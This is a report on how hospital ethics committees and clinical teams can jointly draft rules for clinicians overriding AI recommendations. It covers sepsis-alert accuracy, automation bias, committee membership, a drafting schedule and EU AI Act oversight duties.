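# Writing override rules for clinical AI: how ethics committees and clinical teams can do it together

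## What an override protocol is and what ethics committees do

An override protocol is a set of written rules for cases where a hospital's clinicians disagree with the output of its AI systems. They specify who may act against an AI recommendation, on what grounds, what they must record and who reviews the decision afterwards. Hospitals now use AI to score patients' risks, raise alerts, suggest diagnoses and propose orders, and some of those outputs are wrong for the individual patient. Many hospitals also have a clinical ethics committee, which advises on ethical problems in patient care and can write the rules with the clinicians who will use them.

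Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's electronic system issued an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were not working well enough, and too much fluid could build up in her lungs. The charge nurse insisted because of the alert, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raised her blood pressure without adding volume. Hart believes this averted a life-threatening complication, according to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. The hospital would not comment on the case, but said that AI "supports,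 not supersedes" the judgment of its staff.

The alert may well have been right about the sepsis, but Hart objected to the fluids, which a hospital rule had attached to it. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, objected to a sepsis alert itself. She was sure it was wrong because the algorithm had not taken account of the patient's leukemia. By her account, overriding it would have required a physician's approval, and she could have been disciplined for a wrong call. She drew the blood, and the test came back negative. That alone does not make the test a mistake, since people run tests to find out. The medical center said that the steps after an alert are recommended but not required, and that nurses face no discipline for overriding unless they act blatantly against standards of care. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarises a 2023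 *Wall Street Journal* report, gives both versions. A nurse and her employer disagreed about what the rule was, which is a strong argument for writing it down.

Both cases leave open who decides, on what grounds, and who answers for the result. Who decides seems to vary a good deal. The union National Nurses United surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of that group, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% needed permission from a physician or supervisor. Because the union has a stake in the debate, these figures are better evidence that rules differ than of how common each rule is.

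A clinician may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong AI recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a correct one, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning. Researchers have found that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). California's governor vetoed a bill on protections for clinicians who override AI, according to *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026).

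### Recommendations, overrides and things that resemble overrides

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice. *Clinical Decision Support*, from the US government's health IT office (ONC), lists order sets, data summaries, documentation templates, diagnostic support and alerts among the tools. The eCQI Resource Center's *Clinical decision support (CDS) alerts* divides decision support into passive support, such as an order set, and active support, such as a drug allergy warning. Much of this software follows fixed rules and involves no AI. US regulators treat only some of it as a medical device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is meant to clarify which.

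In this report, an AI recommendation is any output of an AI system that proposes a clinical judgment or action. It comes in four main forms, and disagreeing means something different in each. A risk score gives the clinician nothing to refuse, so disagreeing means giving the number little weight. An alert interrupts, and someone has to respond to it or close it. A proposed diagnosis or order waits for a clinician to accept or reject it. When software acts automatically, such as by adjusting a patient's oxygen flow or reordering an emergency department's queue, the clinician has to notice the change and reverse it, possibly after it has reached the patient. A rule written for alerts, such as "document your reason before proceeding," makes little sense for an automatic oxygen adjustment because the software has already acted.

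An override is a decision by an authorised person to act differently from what an AI recommends for one patient. Several other things resemble an override. The examples below use a hypothetical sepsis alert that comes with an order for fluids.

| Term | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Override | An authorised person acts otherwise than the recommendation proposes, for one patient | The physician orders dopamine instead of fluids |
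| Modification | A clinician follows the recommendation but changes a detail | The nurse gives the same fluids slightly more slowly |
| Deferral | A clinician passes the decision to a colleague | The nurse asks the physician to decide before anything starts |
| Dismissal unread | Someone closes the alert without considering it | A nurse clicks it away to reach the chart |
| Suspension | The hospital switches the system off, or restricts it, for a whole unit or hospital | Managers turn off sepsis alerts in the dialysis unit |

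These categories are harder to separate in practice than in the table. The physician in Nevada clearly overrode the AI. Whether Hart did depends on whether a nurse there had the authority to override it. If not, Hart declined an instruction, and the physician's arrival turned the refusal into something like a deferral. A large enough modification, such as halving the fluid, is effectively an override, so the drafting group (the people from the ethics committee, the clinical team and other departments who write the protocol) has to define where modification ends and override begins. Dismissals are hard to interpret because a click from a nurse who examined the patient can look identical in a software log to one from a nurse who never read the alert. A hospital that counts both as overrides will misjudge its staff and its software.

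Suspending an AI tool is a judgment about the system rather than a patient, so bedside overrides, however many, can't substitute for it. UC Davis Health made a system-level decision about the BioButton, a chest-worn sensor that tracked vital signs. Scientific American reports that the health system ended its pilot because the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

A binding output is an AI or algorithmic result that the clinician at the point of care has no authority to change. A hard stop is a software block that holds an order only until a condition is met, such as a second signature, so the clinician can still go ahead.

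### How often an alert is right

Three numbers determine how worrying an alert should be. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Prevalence is the share of all patients who have the condition.

Hundreds of US hospitals, for example, adopted a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that a later validation across 38,455 hospital stays found a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. The other figures in the validation imply a prevalence of roughly 7%. For 1,000 hospital stays, these rates give the following results.

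| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Only 23 of the 181 alerts are correct, about one in eight. The model's specificity is 83%, but the group without sepsis is so large that the remaining 17% produces many false alerts. The bottom of the table is arguably worse. Among patients with no alert, 47 of 819 have sepsis. That is just under 6%, compared with 7% of all patients, so the absence of an alert is hardly any reassurance.

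The share of alerts that are correct depends on how common sepsis is. In a unit where 30% of patients had sepsis, about 45% of alerts would be correct if the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. A hospital would have to check that they did, since models often perform differently on different patients. Epic has since released a second version of the model, which it says performs better.

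### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In the clearest experiment Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care was at stake, so the experiment is a poor guide to how large the drop would be in an ordinary clinic. It is better evidence that expertise does not remove the effect.

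Clinicians can also be misled when an AI fails to flag a problem. In a small study of ten breast-screening readers, median sensitivity on cancers that the AI had missed was 71% when they read unaided and 39% when they read with AI. Training does not guarantee protection against AI errors. In a trial that NEJM Clinician summarises, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy program worked through six fictitious cases with optional help from ChatGPT. Those offered ChatGPT advice with planted errors scored significantly lower than the rest. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped somewhat.

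Alert fatigue is the opposite failure, in which clinicians dismiss alerts unread. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Health Journalism Glossary* attributes it to alerts and notifications that come too often. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false positives. Hospital policy still required bedside staff to evaluate every one, which pulled them away from patients already at high risk. That is one nurse's estimate, but with numbers like those in the table above, even diligent staff can develop alert fatigue.

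But some of the ignored alerts are correct. The American Medical Association (AMA) describes a study of TREWS, another sepsis alert system, in which patients with sepsis had their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when the alert went unconfirmed. The researchers adjusted for severity, but clinicians may still have confirmed the more obvious cases first. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI support made a right decision much more likely, while incorrect support reduced accuracy below the unaided level.

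An override protocol should prevent two errors. An unjustified override is one that reviewers find was wrong given the information available at the time. An unjustified acceptance is a decision to follow an AI recommendation that reviewers find should have been overridden. The patient's outcome doesn't settle whether an override was justified, because a patient can do badly after a sensible override and well after a careless one.

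The obvious remedy for careless overrides encourages careless agreement with the AI, and vice versa. Written reasons, second signatures and the threat of discipline discourage careless overrides, but they also make agreement the easier choice for staff late in a night shift. Clinicians warned in the *Journal* report that staff who face penalties for overriding will rely on the AI more heavily. A protocol that polices only overrides therefore in effect favors agreement. But if overriding takes a single click and nobody reviews it, staff will override too readily.

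### What ethics committees do, and what they leave to others

Clinical ethics committees consult on difficult cases, teach ethics to staff and committee members, and write and review hospital policy (Celie and Prager, 2016, *Clinical Ethics Consultation*). In 1983 about 1% of US hospitals had such a committee. By 2007 a national survey found a formal process for ethics consultation in every hospital with more than 400 beds.

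A background report in the AMA's *Ethics Consultations* distinguishes requests to explain an ethical question without a particular patient in view, requests to help people think through a dilemma in one case, and requests to resolve an open dispute. Hart's standoff was a dispute, but it was over in minutes. Jeremy Simon's commentary, in the same issue as Celie and Prager's overview, suggests that it can be reasonable to wait two hours for a decision in an emergency department, but a woman whose blood pressure is collapsing may not have two hours. For disagreements that urgent, the committee's useful work is setting policy months earlier. Consultation suits slower disagreements, such as one between a family and a clinical team over an AI-generated prognosis.

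Ethics committees usually have an advisory role. The AMA's Code of Medical Ethics calls on them to act as "advisors and educators rather than decision makers". Nobody has to accept their recommendations, but physicians who decline one should explain their reasoning. A hospital could use almost the same arrangement for AI recommendations. However, only a clinician who disagrees with the AI would have to explain why, and that imbalance encourages automation bias.

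Unlike a clinical ethics committee, a research ethics committee, or institutional review board in the United States, reviews studies on human subjects, normally before they begin. US law has required such boards for federally funded research since the 1970s, after the exposure of the Tuskegee syphilis study and other abuses, but no federal law has ever required hospitals to have a clinical ethics committee. Some countries combine the two. *Hospital/clinical ethics committees' notion* (Hajibabaee, Joolaee and colleagues, 2016) reports that in Croatia 49% of hospital and other institutional committees mainly analysed research protocols, and only a small percentage produced guidelines or similar documents. A hospital with a combined committee should find out whether any of its members have handled a bedside dispute before asking them to help write override rules.

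An AI governance committee approves, monitors and withdraws AI systems. *High-reward, high-risk technologies?* proposes an interdisciplinary committee of this kind, with ethicists, engineers, clinicians, patients, administrators and a lawyer, to approve each tool before use. The committee decides whether the hospital should run the sepsis model at all, so it should also decide whether to suspend it. The override protocol covers what happens to one patient while the model is running. The governance committee and the group responsible for the protocol need each other's information, since a series of well-founded overrides is a reason to re-examine the model.

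Hajibabaee and colleagues report criticisms that ethics committees can erode doctors' professional autonomy, add to an already heavy bureaucracy, and give overcautious advice to protect themselves. An override protocol could create all of these problems, most easily by requiring a form that nobody has time to fill in. Expertise is also uneven. Rasoal, Skovdahl and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical Ethics Support for Healthcare Personnel*, cite a US survey in which only 41% of the people doing ethics consultation had formal supervised training in it. *How to implement a clinical ethics committee in an oncological research hospital* identifies members' lack of training as one of the main barriers at a newer committee in Reggio Emilia, Italy.

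Clinicians know the patients and the workflow. They notice things that seldom reach the electronic record, such as how someone walks or answers a question, and they know which rules will be unworkable on a night shift. The committee has practice in weighing values against each other and in handling disputes so that the junior person gets a fair hearing. Rasoal and colleagues contrast "top-down" ethics support, in which experts advise or even decide, with "bottom-up" support, in which a facilitator helps staff reason about their own cases. They warn that top-down support risks taking moral responsibility away from the staff who must act. This is a reason to have clinicians propose the grounds for overriding and the committee question each one, rather than send a finished text to the ward for comment.

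## Setting up the drafting group and its authority

A short web search found no override protocol that an ethics committee and a clinical team wrote together, and no evaluation of one. Some hospitals may well keep such documents on internal sites, but a hospital that wants clinicians to propose the grounds for overriding, and ethicists to question them, has no published example to follow. For now, the case for any particular drafting group has to rest on how hospitals have organised related work, mostly the approval of AI tools, and on reasoning about who has the relevant knowledge and who stands to gain.

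The closest thing to a template is the *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) from the Kansas Health Institute (KHI), a nonprofit research organisation. It guides hospitals through writing a policy on all their uses of AI. Its minimum list of reviewers has a compliance officer, the chief medical and nursing officers, an IT director, a lawyer and someone from human resources, but no ethicist or patient. KHI also tells hospitals to name the people staff should contact when an AI output looks wrong, such as the charge nurse, then the chief medical officer. In the Nevada emergency department, that rule would have sent Adam Hart first to the charge nurse, who was telling him to start the fluids. A bedside nurse in the drafting session might have spotted this problem quickly.

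### Which committee leads

The ethics committee can lead the drafting, the AI governance committee can lead it if ethicists are among its members, or a joint group can draft the rules and report to both committees.

The best argument for involving the ethics committee in writing override rules is that it usually had no part in choosing the software. *Growing Demand for Ethics Expertise to Evaluate AI Tools Before Use* (Kusterbeck, 2025) cites Michael Zimmer, who directs a centre for data ethics at Marquette University, as saying that developers and IT teams often decide to buy and install AI tools. People who bought a sepsis model have some reason to see overrides as a nuisance. Ethics consultants are also suited to the task because the AMA asks them to balance everyone's concerns while focusing on the patient's needs and values. In an interview with Kusterbeck, the emergency physician Kenneth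 Iserson recommended that ethicists help their hospitals develop a method for resolving cases where clinicians disagree with an AI tool's output.

But ethics committees have hardly any experience of such disputes. *Ethicists Expect Difficult Questions on AI Tools to Come Up During Consults* (Kusterbeck, 2025) reports that Benjamin Collins and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched for ethics consultations involving AI and found no documented cases. They wrote hypothetical cases instead, including one about a physician who doubts an AI tool's suicide-risk warning. Collins pointed out that their institutions have a fair number of AI systems, so the issues may be arising without reaching a consultation. That seems likely, since disputes like Hart's are over too quickly for a consultation. The Vanderbilt search is therefore poor evidence that staff rarely disagree with AI,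 but it does suggest that an ethics committee can't draft a protocol from its own files and will need the clinicians' cases.

An ethics committee also can't change an alert's wording or pull its own data from the software, and some people doubt that it should deal with technology at all. In The Hastings Center's *Why Health Care Organizations Need Technology Ethics Committees*, the hospital chaplain and technology developer Alan Cossitt argues that most ethics cases concern clinical questions rather than the large-scale effects of technology, and proposes a separate committee for those effects. His argument is reasonable for decisions such as whether to buy an algorithm or track staff by location. It is weaker for overrides, because whether a nurse may refuse to give fluids to one patient is a clinical question.

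The AI governance committee has the accuracy data and the purchasing documents, and its members can usually get the software changed. Chief Healthcare Executive's *We established AI guardrails for our health system. Why you should, too* describes such a committee, which includes a chief nursing officer and ethics and legal representatives, though the health system's executives make the final decision on each tool. The legal department chairs Heidelberg University Hospital's *AI Governance Board*, an advisory body created in 2025. Other members come from digital infrastructure, data protection, compliance, human resources, risk management and the staff council, which represents employees. Three professors and a guest from the university also sit on the board.

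*A Governance Framework for the Implementation and Operation of AI Applications*, by Apfelbacher, Koçman and colleagues in Erlangen, Germany, recommends an AI committee with members from ethics, IT, data protection, medical informatics and the hospital's leadership, plus a patient representative. The committee would advise departments and could adjust or reject an AI application. The researchers based this recommendation on the literature and on interviews in 2023 with seven experts from two university hospitals, whom they asked to play roles. In one scenario, a head of radiotherapy wants the hospital to get an AI system that identifies which parts of a tumour will resist radiation. The experts disagreed sharply about the committee, and some thought it would be burdensome or redundant.

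Apfelbacher and colleagues say a human should make the final decision when people and an AI system disagree. An override protocol also has to specify which human, because Hart, the charge nurse and the physician would all qualify.

*Expert Evaluation of an AI Governance and Ethics Framework* (Apfelbacher, Christoforaki and colleagues, 2026) collected feedback from project partners on a framework and checklist that a university hospital had put into use. The partners found the framework promising, but some parts unclear or hard to fit into the daily routine. Their feedback measures acceptance of the framework and can't show whether patients were any safer.

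The main weakness of leaving the drafting to an AI governance committee is that the people who approved a tool would also write the rules for disregarding it. A single ethicist on a committee with ten administrators is unlikely to correct for that.

A joint group is more cumbersome, but UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, has a working model of something close to one. Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, describe how UW Health first set up a separate workgroup for each AI tool. The workgroups were quick and knew their tools well, but nobody oversaw all of them. UW Health then created a central committee, which sets principles and commissions a subcommittee for each application. The subcommittees draw on physicians, nurses, data scientists and bioethicists, and they keep meeting after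 a tool goes live. By 2022 UW Health had overseen ten deployments, retired two tools that no longer served their purpose and stopped one before it reached patients.

Liao and colleagues work in the system they describe, and they report decisions rather than patients' outcomes. Their account shows that a hospital can run two tiers and keep operating, but not that the tiers improve care. Their practice of evaluating the intervention that follows from an algorithm, as well as the algorithm itself, is especially useful here because the intervention was the problem in Hart's case.

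For a hospital that already has both committees, a joint group for each tool is probably the best choice, provided that each committee checks different things. The ethics committee should ask whether the grounds for overriding are fair and protect patients, and the AI governance committee should ask whether they fit the tool's known failures and whether the software can support them. Otherwise, each committee may assume that the other has checked the draft. In a small hospital with a single AI tool, the ethics committee can lead the drafting and include whoever runs the IT system. If a hospital's ethics committee mainly reviews research, as many in Croatia do, the AI governance committee should lead and bring in an experienced clinical ethicist from elsewhere.

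### Who approves the protocol and who can block it

One person or body should have the power to approve the protocol, and everyone in the drafting group should know who it is before the first meeting. KHI recommends the highest-ranking official accountable for the policy, such as the chief executive or the chair of the board. For an override protocol, the chief medical officer and the chief nursing officer should both sign first, because it determines what physicians and nurses may refuse to do. If only physicians sign, a clause requiring nurses to get a physician's permission could easily pass with little discussion.

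Giving a committee a veto over the protocol needs more care. The Erlangen researchers would let their committee reject an AI application, but rejecting a protocol has different consequences. A hospital that rejects an AI tool carries on as before, while one that rejects an override protocol may keep using the tool with no rules for disagreeing with it, which is the problem the protocol was supposed to fix.

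A veto should be narrow and should expire. The hospital's lawyer could block a clause that breaks the law, and the AI governance committee could block one that the software can't carry out, but whoever bought the tool should have no veto. The lawyer or committee would have to give written reasons and propose alternative wording within, say, two weeks. Otherwise, the draft would go to the approver as it stands.

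It is less clear whether the ethics committee should have a veto. If everyone can ignore its advice, the committee may have no influence. Yet a veto would turn advisers into decision makers, contrary to the AMA's account of their role, and would make the committee partly responsible for every bedside decision under the rules. It would be better to let the committee attach a written dissent that the approver must answer in writing before signing, because this makes the committee awkward to ignore without giving it control.

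### Members and their interests

The most detailed account of who should contribute what is EURAID (European Responsible AI Development), a framework for hospitals that build their own AI systems. Schönfelder and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital "In-House" Medical Device Development and Implementation*. They developed it through individual consultations, four workshops with between 5 and 25 participants each, and a four-month consensus process. They match each group to a contribution; for instance, employee representatives defend working conditions and quality managers monitor patient safety. They also warn against pretending that everyone has an equal say in everything, since people who discover otherwise lose trust. A drafting group should therefore tell each member at the outset what they will decide and what they will only advise on.

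The table below compares the membership of these bodies and frameworks, and what each offers on overrides.

| Body or framework | Ethics | Nurses | Patients | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erlangen framework (Apfelbacher and colleagues) | Yes | None named | One representative | A human makes the final decision; no procedure |
| Heidelberg University Hospital | No reserved seat | No reserved seat | No reserved seat | Nothing in the board's published remit |
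| UW Health (Liao and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, on tool workgroups | None among the common roles | No procedure |
| EURAID (Schönfelder and colleagues) | Not among the key stakeholders | As users or clinical experts | As users | More human oversight for riskier tools; no procedure |
| KHI | Not on the minimum list | Chief nursing officer | Not on the minimum list | Clinicians check AI findings; staff have a named contact |

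Members may have backgrounds that the list of seats does not show, so the table is a guide to whom each body thought it necessary to include. All five bodies deal mainly with whether and how a hospital should adopt AI, and none provides a procedure for a clinician who disagrees with the AI about a particular patient.

The most important members of the drafting group are the nurses who use the tool. In both the Nevada and Sacramento cases, a nurse objected. A chief nursing officer can't fill this role alone, because senior managers seldom see how staff handle an alert at four in the morning. At a focus group in Houston, one clinician said of the sepsis alerts that "you've figured out what you need to click to get past it". The group should include at least two bedside nurses, one of them from the night shift, since a lone nurse may find it hard to contradict a room of senior people. The hospital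 should also pay for cover for their shifts, or the nurses will miss the meetings.

The physicians in the group should be ones who receive the tool's output, rather than the department's AI enthusiast. They know which bedside findings count against a recommendation. They also know when a nurse can realistically reach them, which matters if the draft requires the nurse to get their permission.

If the clinicians want to allow overrides "on clinical judgment", the ethicist should ask whose judgment they mean, and whether a junior nurse and a consultant would be treated the same for using it. The informatics specialist explains what the software can record and whether the hospital can change it. Some AI sits inside larger products whose makers do not market it as an algorithm. Liao and colleagues admit that even their committee may miss such tools, so someone has to look for them.

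A patient safety officer brings incident reports, including cases where staff followed a wrong recommendation. Clinicians are less likely to bring up those cases, because nobody argued about them at the time. The lawyer checks the draft against the law and the hospital's other commitments. KHI points out that any enforcement measures have to be consistent with medical staff bylaws and employment agreements, so human resources may need to agree to any promise about discipline. A staff representative can also be useful, because an override log could easily become a system for monitoring staff behaviour or performance. In Germany, as Schönfelder and colleagues note, employee representatives have a legal say when an employer adopts such a system.

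Patients are the members a hospital is most likely to leave out, since they don't operate the tool and may not know it exists. But they bear the results of its errors, and they are likely to ask questions that staff would not, such as whether a patient's own objection to an AI recommendation is a ground for overriding it, or who tells the family that the nurse disagreed with the tool. In the EURAID workshops, the researchers treated their experts as potential patients too, and they also got feedback from two international patient organisations. This is a weak substitute for patient members, because a regulatory specialist who might fall ill one day lacks the experience of someone who has spent three weeks in intensive care. Two former patients of a unit that uses the tool would be better, and the reason for having two is the same as for nurses.

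Conflicts of interest come mainly from the tool's developer and its purchaser. The group needs the developer's knowledge of where the system fails, preferably in writing, but the developer also benefits when clinicians follow the tool. The simplest solution is for developers to attend as witnesses, answer questions, and leave before the group discusses the grounds for overriding. Clinicians who helped to build an in-house model count as developers, even if they also use it on the ward.

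EURAID would put a single "AI-system owner" in charge of a core team and make that person primarily accountable for how the system performs. That makes sense for building a tool. For override rules, the same arrangement would have the owner chair the drafting group, even though the owner's reputation suffers most when staff reject the system's advice.

The executive who bought the tool has a similar problem. If the business case assumed that staff would act on most recommendations, every override looks like a lost saving. The executive should give the group the contract and the expected benefits, but should not chair it or write the draft. The hospital's lawyer has a less obvious conflict, because the lawyer represents the hospital, whose interests after a bad outcome may differ from those of the nurse who made the decision. Members with a conflict can't always recuse themselves, particularly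 in a small hospital where one manager bought the system and also runs it, so every member should declare their interests in writing, and the approver should see the declarations along with the draft.

### Whether ethics committees are ready

Ethicists are in demand for this work, at least among people already involved in it. In 2025, researchers from Rice University and Baylor College of Medicine held three online focus groups with 19 clinicians, developers, administrators, ethicists and patient advocates at the Texas Medical Center in Houston. *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that participants agreed development teams should have a designated bioethicist. One developer compared the role to that of a security specialist, who is needed because nobody expects every programmer to be a security expert. Participants also wanted independent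 auditors who had not come to depend on the tools.

The researchers contacted 173 people to recruit those 19, and only three attended the session on how clinicians use AI. They also looked for people with leadership experience in health AI, so the findings are informed opinions. They can't show how common those opinions are or whether an ethicist improves a tool. The disagreements may be more useful to a drafting group than the agreement. Participants split over whether the clinician should bear full responsibility for errors involving AI or share it with developers and the hospital. Clinicians worried about the burden of telling patients that AI was used in their care, while patient advocates thought patients should know. A drafting group will probably split along the same lines and need time for both questions.

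Training has lagged behind the demand. Aucouturier and Grinbaum (2025), in *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics*, cite a 2017 review of ethics training that covered 66 empirical studies and 106 courses, none of which included targeted training on AI in healthcare. That review is old, but in *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, members and staff of research ethics committees in Tanzania describe training that still concentrates on conventional ethics and clinical trials.

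Aucouturier and Grinbaum designed a three-hour course on AI and ran it for research ethics committees in France and South Africa. Participants get a checklist and a glossary of twelve terms in advance. They spend about an hour on the basics of AI, an hour reviewing mock projects in groups and an hour comparing their conclusions. Aucouturier and Grinbaum warn that a completed checklist can give a false impression of ethical clearance, so participants practise picking out the few serious concerns. The evidence for the course consists of participants' comments. A clinical ethics committee could keep the format and replace the mock projects with disputed AI recommendations from its own wards.

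All this supports the common objection that ethics committees are too untechnical to write rules about AI. Ethicists reply that they need only a working knowledge. Collins told Kusterbeck that nobody can expect ethicists to be technical experts, but that they should know how to judge the data behind a system, how regulators and the hospital evaluated it, and what its limits are. Ethicists have an interest in saying so, but the reply is mostly right for this task, because the most important technical question is the narrow one of when the tool goes wrong and for which patients. Someone from informatics can answer it, and the other members need to know enough to notice an evasive answer. A fair test is whether each of them can explain why only about one in eight of the sepsis alerts discussed earlier would be correct.

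The other objection is that committees are too slow, which matters for drafting as well as for bedside disputes because the tool keeps running while the group deliberates. UW Health's experience suggests that small groups that each handle one tool can move quickly if a central committee has already settled the principles. Under KHI's approach, if an urgent decision on a high-risk tool can't wait for an advisory body's next meeting, the hospital goes ahead under its normal approval process and reports back afterwards, and the equivalent for overrides is an interim rule.

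### A sequence of meetings

The interim rule should come before any discussion of principles. It can be a single page stating who may decline an AI recommendation today, whom to call in a disagreement, and whom to call if the disagreement is with that person. In Sacramento, a page like this would at least have settled what the rule was.

After that, a group working on one tool could finish in about eleven weeks. KHI suggests two or three working sessions for a whole AI policy, followed by legal and leadership review. The schedule proposed below is slower because it adds training and a trial with staff. No hospital has tested it.

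| Week | Meeting | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The approver meets the chairs of both committees | Interim rule; a one-page charter naming the tool, the members and the approver |
| 2 | Members do a three-hour training session with mock cases | Declarations of interest; a short glossary |
| 4 | Nurses and physicians demonstrate the tool and describe real disagreements | A map of each output, who sees it and what happens next; about ten cases |
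| 6 | Clinicians propose grounds for overriding and the others question them | A list of agreed grounds and a list of disputes |
| 8 | Staff from outside the group, including the night shift, try the first draft on the cases | A second draft |
| 9–10 | The lawyer, both committees and senior managers review the draft | Written objections with alternative wording |
| 11 | The group answers the objections and the approver decides | A signed protocol with a review date |

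The week 4 cases need to include some where staff followed the AI and should not have, or the group will probably forget about unjustified acceptance. Two people, ideally the ethicist and a clinician who uses the tool, should write the draft between meetings, because when the whole group writes, each member tends to add a clause.

The week 8 trial is the step the group is most likely to drop if it falls behind schedule, and it's the one to protect. Someone who has never seen the draft should be able to find out within about a minute whether they may refuse the fluids. If they can't, the draft needs more work, however good its reasoning. Names and phone numbers should go in an appendix, as KHI advises, so the hospital can update them without reopening the policy.

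The best tool to start with is probably the one staff argue about most, because cases will be easy to find. The next group can then reuse the charter, the training and much of the wording. Liao and colleagues say they would build their system the same way again, adding structure as the number of tools grew. They doubt they could have justified a central committee before they had several tools to oversee.

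## Checking what law, regulators and accreditors already require

In the schedule proposed earlier, the lawyer reviews the draft in weeks 9 and 10, which is late to discover that a clause is unlawful. The lawyer should instead bring a page of legal limits to the week 4 meeting, before the clinicians propose any grounds for overriding. The page can be short because, as of December 2026, many of the relevant EU and US rules apply to software makers and insurers. The rules that apply to hospitals mostly require competent people to be in charge, without specifying who may overrule what.

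Licensing laws determine what each profession may do, whether or not AI is involved, and a hospital policy can't expand what they allow. A protocol could let a registered nurse decline to start the fluids in the Nevada case, but it could not let that nurse prescribe dopamine instead.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, from deployers, who use it, such as a hospital that buys a sepsis model. In *The EU AI Act*, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) expect many diagnostic tools, decision support systems and triage algorithms to count as high-risk.

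According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, providers must build such systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can understand the systems' capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. Overseers must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. They must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

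The three verbs fit the different forms of AI recommendation quite well. A clinician disregards a risk score, overrides a proposed order and reverses an automatic change to a patient's oxygen. But the article does not specify whether pressing the stop button halts the system for one patient or for the whole ward. A nurse who stops the software for one patient should not switch it off for everyone else, so the protocol should assign those two powers separately.

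Article 14 requires providers to enable human oversight only "as appropriate and proportionate", and only for the people assigned to it. If a hospital assigns oversight only to physicians, Article 14 gives a bedside nurse no power. The article requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Because that rule checks decisions to follow the AI, a hospital can't cite Article 14 as its reason for requiring a second signature on an override.

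The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, in this case hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Suppose a hospital makes nurses responsible for checking alerts but lets them reject one only with a physician's permission. Those nurses lack authority over the alerts they oversee, which is hard to reconcile with the article. The hospital could instead name the physician as overseer, but then a physician would have to be reachable at night.

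Hospitals are otherwise free to organise oversight as they like, within the measures the provider has set. They must also follow the provider's instructions for use, so the drafting group has to read them. If the instructions require a physician to confirm each output, the protocol can't drop that step.

Two other duties in Article 26 belong in the protocol. If the hospital has reason to think that a system may be dangerous even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend the system and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. A governance committee that meets every second month can't do that alone, so someone on call needs the power to suspend the system. The hospital must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Those logs may well show that a nurse closed an alert but not why. A hospital that reviews its overrides once a year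 will need to keep the logs for longer than six months.

### Which date applies to medical devices

Neither article applies to hospitals yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed both because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk because of the product-safety laws in Annex I. Section A of Annex I includes the EU's regulations on medical devices and on in vitro diagnostics (laboratory and similar tests). The duties therefore start on 2 August 2028, a year later than before, for AI in medical devices that need an outside body's assessment.

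The earlier date, December 2027, applies to some hospital tools. Annex III lists systems that triage emergency patients, so software that reorders an emergency department's queue could fall under it. If such software is also a medical device, the hospital would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

Older advice on these dates is unreliable. Dennstädt and colleagues published their compliance guide in June 2026, a few weeks before the Omnibus became law, and built it around a deadline of August 2026. Their description of the duties remains more useful than their dates. They also cite an EU study in which only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready for the Act, so hospitals probably welcomed the delay.

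The duties may never apply to many existing tools. A system already on the market when the duties take effect for it is exempt until its design changes significantly. The date it entered the market is the date the first unit of that type and model went on sale. A sepsis model launched in 2027 and not significantly redesigned could stay in use in a private hospital for years without Article 26 applying to it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed, so a public hospital should find out whether it counts as a public authority.

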